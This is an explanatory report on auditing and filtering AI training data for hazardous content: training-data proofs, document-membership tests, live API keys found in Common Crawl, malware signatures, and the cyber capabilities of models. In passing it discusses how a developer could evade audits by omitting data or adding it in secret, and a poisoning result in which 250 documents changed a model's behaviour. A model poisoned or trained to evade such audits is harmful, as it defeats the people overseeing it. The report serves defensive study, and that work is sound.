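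Cryptography can remove the need to trust a chip, but it requires much more computation. *Homomorphic inference of deep neural networks for zero-knowledge verification of nuclear warheads* concerns running a neural network on warhead measurements that stay encrypted throughout. Perry and Zhukov (2025), in *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads*, propose that countries publish sealed records of their warheads and prove mathematically that the records comply with a treaty. These proofs too concern the records and calculations a party supplies. If a developer leaves the worst files out of the dataset it submits, every method in this group will correctly assess the submitted files but miss the omitted ones.

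### Proving which data produced a model

To close that gap, a developer would have to prove that the model came from the dataset the auditor checked. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposes a way to test such a claim. The developer saves copies of the model, called checkpoints, at regular points during training, then gives them to the auditor along with the training data and code. The auditor could repeat the whole training run, but that would take as much computation as the original, so the researchers combine three checks that take less, two of them new.

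The first relies on the fact that a model predicts a text unusually well just after training on it. For a text d and a checkpoint W, they define

memorisation = average loss on held-out texts − loss on d

where loss measures how badly the model predicts a text. If the developer's account is true, memorisation of each batch of data should jump at the checkpoint that follows it. Checkpoints that the developer has made up do not show this pattern.

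The second check makes it hard to invent a false dataset afterwards. A hash of the dataset determines both the model's random starting weights and the order of the training data. Changing one bit of a document would produce a completely different order, which would not match the pattern of memorisation in the checkpoints.

In the third check, which comes from earlier research, the auditor repeats the training between two checkpoints and compares the results. This takes a lot of compute, so the auditor does it only for a few segments, such as those in which the weights changed by a suspicious amount.

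Running the first two checks on 1% of the data would take about 1.3% as much compute as training did. The experiments split the training of a small model, GPT-2, into 18 segments, so repeating one segment would add another 5.6%. The checks caught every attack previously published against a related kind of proof.

These checks are weakest at detecting secret additions, which an auditor of hazardous data most needs to find. The memorisation check can't find them because the auditor doesn't know which documents to test. Choi and colleagues detected an undeclared addition equal to 5% of one segment by looking for a jump in the weights and then repeating the segment. The addition was about 25 million tokens, equivalent to 25,000 documents of 1,000 tokens each. They say that their checks would miss a modest addition to a few segments. In the poisoning experiment described earlier, 250 documents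 were enough to change a model's behaviour.

The checks also do not cover reinforcement learning, which developers now rely on heavily, because the model learns from its own attempts at tasks and nobody knows that data in advance. And the auditor has to receive all the training data, which is impossible if some of it is classified or illegal to possess. Choi and colleagues suggest running the checks on an isolated computer that both sides trust, so that the auditor would hold only hashes. Their tests catch known attacks but offer no mathematical guarantee against new ones. Full cryptographic proofs of training could give one, but Choi and colleagues considered them impractically slow.

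### Testing whether a model has seen a document

An auditor with no access to the training data can still look for traces of it in the finished model. *A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models* (Niu, Ge and Huang, November 2026) describes a method for this that needs only the probabilities the model gives to each token of a text.

The method splits a document into passages and measures how easily the model predicts each one, including its least predictable words. It combines these measurements into a score for the document, giving weight to strong signals from a few passages. It then compares the score with those of similar documents that the model definitely did not train on. If only one in 1,000 of those documents scores as high, the model probably trained on the document being tested.

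When auditors check many documents, some will score highly by chance. A strict correction for 10,000 documents would divide the 5% significance threshold by 10,000, giving one in 200,000 for each document. Reaching that threshold would require about 200,000 comparison documents. Niu and colleagues offer two less demanding tests. One checks whether the scores of the whole collection differ from those of the comparison documents. The other produces a list of suspect documents and limits the expected share of false accusations on it, for example to 10%.

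These guarantees depend on the comparison documents being similar to the documents under test. In one of the four case studies, the books presumed to be in the training data came out in or before 2021 and the comparison books in 2023. A model may predict older books better even if it wasn't trained on them, for example because its training data includes quotations from them. A second case study avoids this problem by using scientific papers that the developer had set aside at random or in an official split before training.

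For secret documents, the method is better at showing that a developer trained on them than at showing that it didn't. The default assumption is that a document was not in the training data, so a weak signal counts as no finding. A model could also have learned the same secret from another text. The auditor has to run the secret documents through the model, and sending them to the developer's servers would disclose them. The developer would therefore have to hand over the model for testing on a government computer.

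## Cyber content: live credentials and malicious code

Web pages that developers use as training data sometimes contain working passwords and API keys, which programs use to log in to online services. Anyone can find out whether a key works by trying it, whereas only a cleared expert can judge whether a nuclear document is accurate. *Research finds 12,000 ‘Live’ API Keys and Passwords in DeepSeek's Training Data* (Leon, 2025) describes how Truffle Security, which makes software for finding leaked secrets, did this on a large scale with keys and passwords in Common Crawl, the web archive from which LAION took its image links.

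### The Common Crawl scan

Truffle used the archive for December 2024, which holds 2.67 billion web pages in 400 terabytes of compressed data. The scan had four steps:

1. Twenty servers downloaded the archive's 90,000 files and split each one into separate records.
2. TruffleHog, the company's open-source scanner, searched the records for strings that looked like keys or passwords for services it knew.
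3. The scanner tried each candidate on the service it seemed to belong to.
4. It saved only the ones that worked.

The scan found 11,908 distinct live secrets of 219 types. About 63% appeared on more than one page, and a single key for Walk Score, a service that rates neighbourhoods' walkability, appeared 57,029 times. Live secrets appeared on 2.76 million pages, or about one page in 970. Someone has to cancel each of the 11,908 secrets, but the number of pages is a better guide to how often a model would be trained on them.

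The article's title overstates its evidence. Truffle had no access to the training data of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, and could not tell which Common Crawl pages DeepSeek had used. DeepSeek also released its V3 model in December 2024, almost certainly too early to have trained it on that month's Common Crawl archive.

Trying each key makes the scan's precision close to 100% without any human reviewer. Its recall is unknown. The scanner can't recognise a password that looks like an ordinary word, or test a key for a private server it can't reach. Leon writes that strings which merely resembled secrets far outnumbered the live ones, and some of those lookalikes may have been real keys that the check failed to confirm.

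An auditor could lawfully measure part of the recall by opening accounts with several services and planting the keys from those accounts in a copy of the archive. These keys would be live, so the auditor would not need a proxy, but the result would apply only to keys of those types in similar surroundings.

Truffle contacted the services whose customers were most affected, and they cancelled or replaced several thousand keys. It chose not to write to some 12,000 website owners because many would not have understood the problem and spam filters might have blocked the messages. Thousands of other keys may have stayed live in an archive that anyone can download and scan. Cancelling a key makes every copy of it useless, including copies in datasets that people have already downloaded, whereas copies of an abuse image cannot be disabled.

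Leon also worries that models trained on such pages learn to write passwords directly into code, which is bad practice. The scan did not test whether they do. If they do, they can learn the habit from dead keys as easily as from live ones, so a developer should remove everything that looks like a key. *ClawHub Security Signals* (2026) describes this step for a dataset of more than 67,000 add-ons for AI agents. Before publishing it, the researchers blanked out 387 strings that resembled secrets, and TruffleHog then found no working ones.

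### Whether testing a key is legal

A scanner can confirm that a key works only by using it on somebody else's account. In the US, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer without authorisation and obtain information from it. Finding a key on a public page is not permission from its owner. The UK's Computer Misuse Act also covers attempts to gain access that a person knows is unauthorised, so even a failed login could be an offence.

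Leon does not discuss the law. Truffle's risk of prosecution was probably small, since it was trying to get the keys cancelled and, under a 2022 US Justice Department policy, federal prosecutors should not charge people for good-faith security research. But the policy does not bind state prosecutors or prevent a lawsuit.

Testing a key can also have side effects. One page in the archive contained 17 live Slack webhooks, web addresses that post messages to a company's chat channels. Testing them carelessly would have sent messages to the company's staff.

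Sending the suspected keys to the services that issued them would be safer. Each service could look them up in its own records without logging in to anyone's account, and cancel the live ones. This would not work for a password to a private server, because no outside company has a record of it.

Malware (malicious software) and undisclosed flaws in software raise different problems:

| Material | Holding a copy | Confirming what it is |
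|---|---|---|
| Malware | Usually lawful without criminal intent | Run it on an isolated computer |
| Leaked key | Often lawful without criminal intent | Use it, which may be a crime, or ask the service that issued it |
| Undisclosed flaw | Often lawful, but dangerous if it leaks | Test it on the auditor's own copy of the software |

An auditor who finds an undisclosed software flaw in a dataset should tell the software's maintainers privately and give them time to fix it. Until they fix it, the auditor cannot safely publish the evidence. Testing the flaw on someone else's system could break the same laws as testing a key.

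### Hashes and signatures for malware

Malware is usually lawful to hold, so researchers share it on a scale that would be impossible with abuse images. *AVScan2Vec* (2023) describes using VirusTotal, a service that checks files with many antivirus programs, to look up 40.3 million samples from the malware collection VirusShare.

Antivirus companies identify known malware by cryptographic hashes, similarity digests (the file equivalent of perceptual hashes) and signatures. A signature is a sequence of bytes or a rule typical of one family of malware, so it can also catch versions nobody has seen before.

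Researchers can also share information about malware without sharing the programs. *EMBER2024* (2025), a dataset for testing malware detectors, provides numerical descriptions that cannot be run, rather than the files themselves. It labels files as malicious or harmless based on antivirus results from VirusTotal. If all the antivirus programs miss a piece of malware, the dataset may label it harmless, and a detector that also misses it would be scored as correct.

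Developers have used signatures to clean training data. *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (2024) describes scanning 654 million files, most of them source code, with the free antivirus program ClamAV and removing 59,442, or about one in 11,000. Unlike Amazon, which chose a loose threshold, the team left out signatures prone to false alarms, so the scan probably missed more malicious files. The number removed does not show how much malicious code remained.

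Such a scan probably misses a lot. Antivirus companies write signatures mainly for files that could infect a computer, and the source code used to build such a file may contain none of the bytes in its signature. Someone can also rename everything in the code or translate it into another programming language without changing what it does. A model can learn from a tutorial that explains an attack but contains no malicious file. The scan would also miss planted documents like those in the poisoning experiment, which contained no malicious code.

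### Knowledge that defenders need

A classifier could identify a text's subject instead of looking for particular bytes. *On excluding dangerous information from training*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggested that this would be easy for offensive cybersecurity. It proposed removing examples of specific vulnerabilities, including everything in the CVE list, a public catalogue of known software flaws.

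*RedSage* (2026) describes filtering a web collection of about 15 trillion tokens for text about security to train a security model. Separating attack from defence is much harder than finding such text. Companies use the descriptions of flaws in the CVE list to decide what to repair, and attackers can use the same descriptions to decide what to exploit. A model trained without this material would be worse at helping programmers write safe code.

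Lee, Han and Yun (2026), in *Mark, Don't Erase*, propose keeping the hazardous text and marking it. During further training, they put a special token before each hazardous sentence. They then trained the model to answer hazardous questions with the token and refuse them without it. Users get the model without the token, so it normally refuses these questions.

In the main biology test, accuracy on hazardous questions fell from 79.2% to 17.9%, while average accuracy on ordinary biology, virology and non-science questions fell from 79.7% to 74.2%. The method also worked better than the alternatives in a cybersecurity test, but it needed extra harmless examples because harmless and hazardous text were closer together than in biology. The model still has the hazardous knowledge, so this approach suits only companies that keep their model's weights private.

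### Attempts to filter cyber content

Nobody appears to have published an experiment that removed attack code and hacking guides from training data and then measured how well the model could attack software. The filtering experiments by O'Brien and colleagues and by Anthropic did not cover cybersecurity.

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest published test. It introduced GRAM, a method that keeps sensitive knowledge in removable modules, and compared it with ordinary filtering on four subjects: virology, nuclear physics, the programming language Lisp and cybersecurity. The cybersecurity data were research papers on security, cryptography, networks and operating systems, totaling about 40 million tokens in the main experiment.

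They measured how much a model had learned about a removed subject by its compute ratio:

compute ratio = training an unfiltered model needs to predict the subject equally well ÷ the unfiltered model's full training

A ratio of 1 means the filter had no effect. Even a perfect filter would not bring the ratio to 0, because a model can predict much of any text from its general knowledge of language.

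In one test, the researchers hid the subject labels on half of the data. The filter treated unlabelled text as harmless, so it missed harmful text as a filter with poor recall would. The compute ratio for the removed subjects averaged 0.85, meaning the filtered model had learned as much about them as an unfiltered one learns in 85% of its training. GRAM's ratio was 0.60 with the same incomplete labels. With complete labels, filtering worked better on larger models, as Rathi and Radford had found with medicine.

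These results provide little evidence about hacking, because Roland and colleagues measured how well models predicted academic papers, not how well they could break into a computer. They also labelled text by its source, so they did not test whether a classifier could recognise hazardous security content. Any security content in the web pages and computer code elsewhere in the training data remained there.

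Anthropic has tried to limit the cyber skills of a commercial model, Claude Opus 4.7. According to ITPro, the company said that "during its training we experimented with efforts to differentially reduce these capabilities". It did not describe the method in that statement, so it is unclear whether filtering was involved. *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, Zvi Mowshowitz's review of the model's documentation, describes its cyber skills as similar to those of Opus 4.6, although it was more capable overall. This is consistent with a partly successful effort, but a fair test would require comparing the model with a copy trained without that effort.

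### Flaws that are in no dataset

A filter that removes descriptions of known flaws cannot remove flaws that nobody has found yet. ITPro reports that Anthropic's Mythos model found previously unknown flaws during testing, including some that had gone unnoticed for nearly three decades. A model can find such flaws by reading a program's code and working out how it might fail, which uses the same skills as ordinary programming.

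Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 in July 2026. In Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5*, the company says that it "intentionally avoided" training both this model and its predecessor, Opus 4.8, on cyber tasks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) compares them with Mythos 5, a more capable model at cyber tasks:

| Test, with safeguards off | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-source targets in which the model found a flaw | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80% |
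| Complete exploits on those targets | 0 | 4 | 13 |
| Attempts that produced a working Firefox exploit | 8.8% | 52.4% | 88.4% |
| Multi-stage attack scenarios completed | 24.4% | 33.7% | 47.0% |

An exploit is code that uses a flaw to make a program do what the attacker wants. Opus 5 was about as good as Mythos 5 at finding flaws but clearly worse at exploiting them. It still wrote six times as many working Firefox exploits as Opus 4.8, and Anthropic attributes the improvement to greater general ability. The Firefox test left out some of the browser's defences, so these exploits might not have worked on an ordinary user's computer. Anthropic's later Mythos 5.1 does substantially better than Opus 5 on almost all the cyber tests the company reports.

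This shows that a developer cannot keep cyber skills low just by leaving out deliberate training in them. It does not directly test filtering, which would remove text about security, because Opus 5 may have read a great deal of such text. A model that has never read about a type of flaw might find it harder to recognise, but it could look the subject up. O'Brien and colleagues found that models filtered for biology can use information that someone gives them, and an AI agent attacking a program can often read the program's own code.

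Other evidence suggests that the choice of training data still matters. *Feyospace-v1* (2026) compares models on capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver breaks into a practice system to find a hidden string. Two of the models were built from the same starting model, which solved about 20% of one set of challenges. After further training on different data, one solved 23% and the other only 5%, so training for coding does not automatically improve hacking.

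Some success on such challenges also comes from memory. *CTFusion* (2026) tested two older models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. When told to rely on their own reasoning and not on published solutions, they solved 35 out of 360 challenges, down from 49. Some of that drop could be chance. An instruction also cannot make a model forget what it has read, so removing published solutions from the training data might have a larger effect. But the attack scenarios in Anthropic's table were new and private, so Opus 5 could not have memorised their solutions.

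Filtering could still remove ready-made exploits, which might make a weak model less useful to a beginner. With a stronger model, a developer has to test what the finished model can do and control how people use it. Anthropic lets Opus 5 look for flaws in source code, which helps programmers repair them, but uses classifiers to block requests to write exploits. A developer cannot enforce classifiers on a model whose weights anyone can download, so it would need to run the tests before release.
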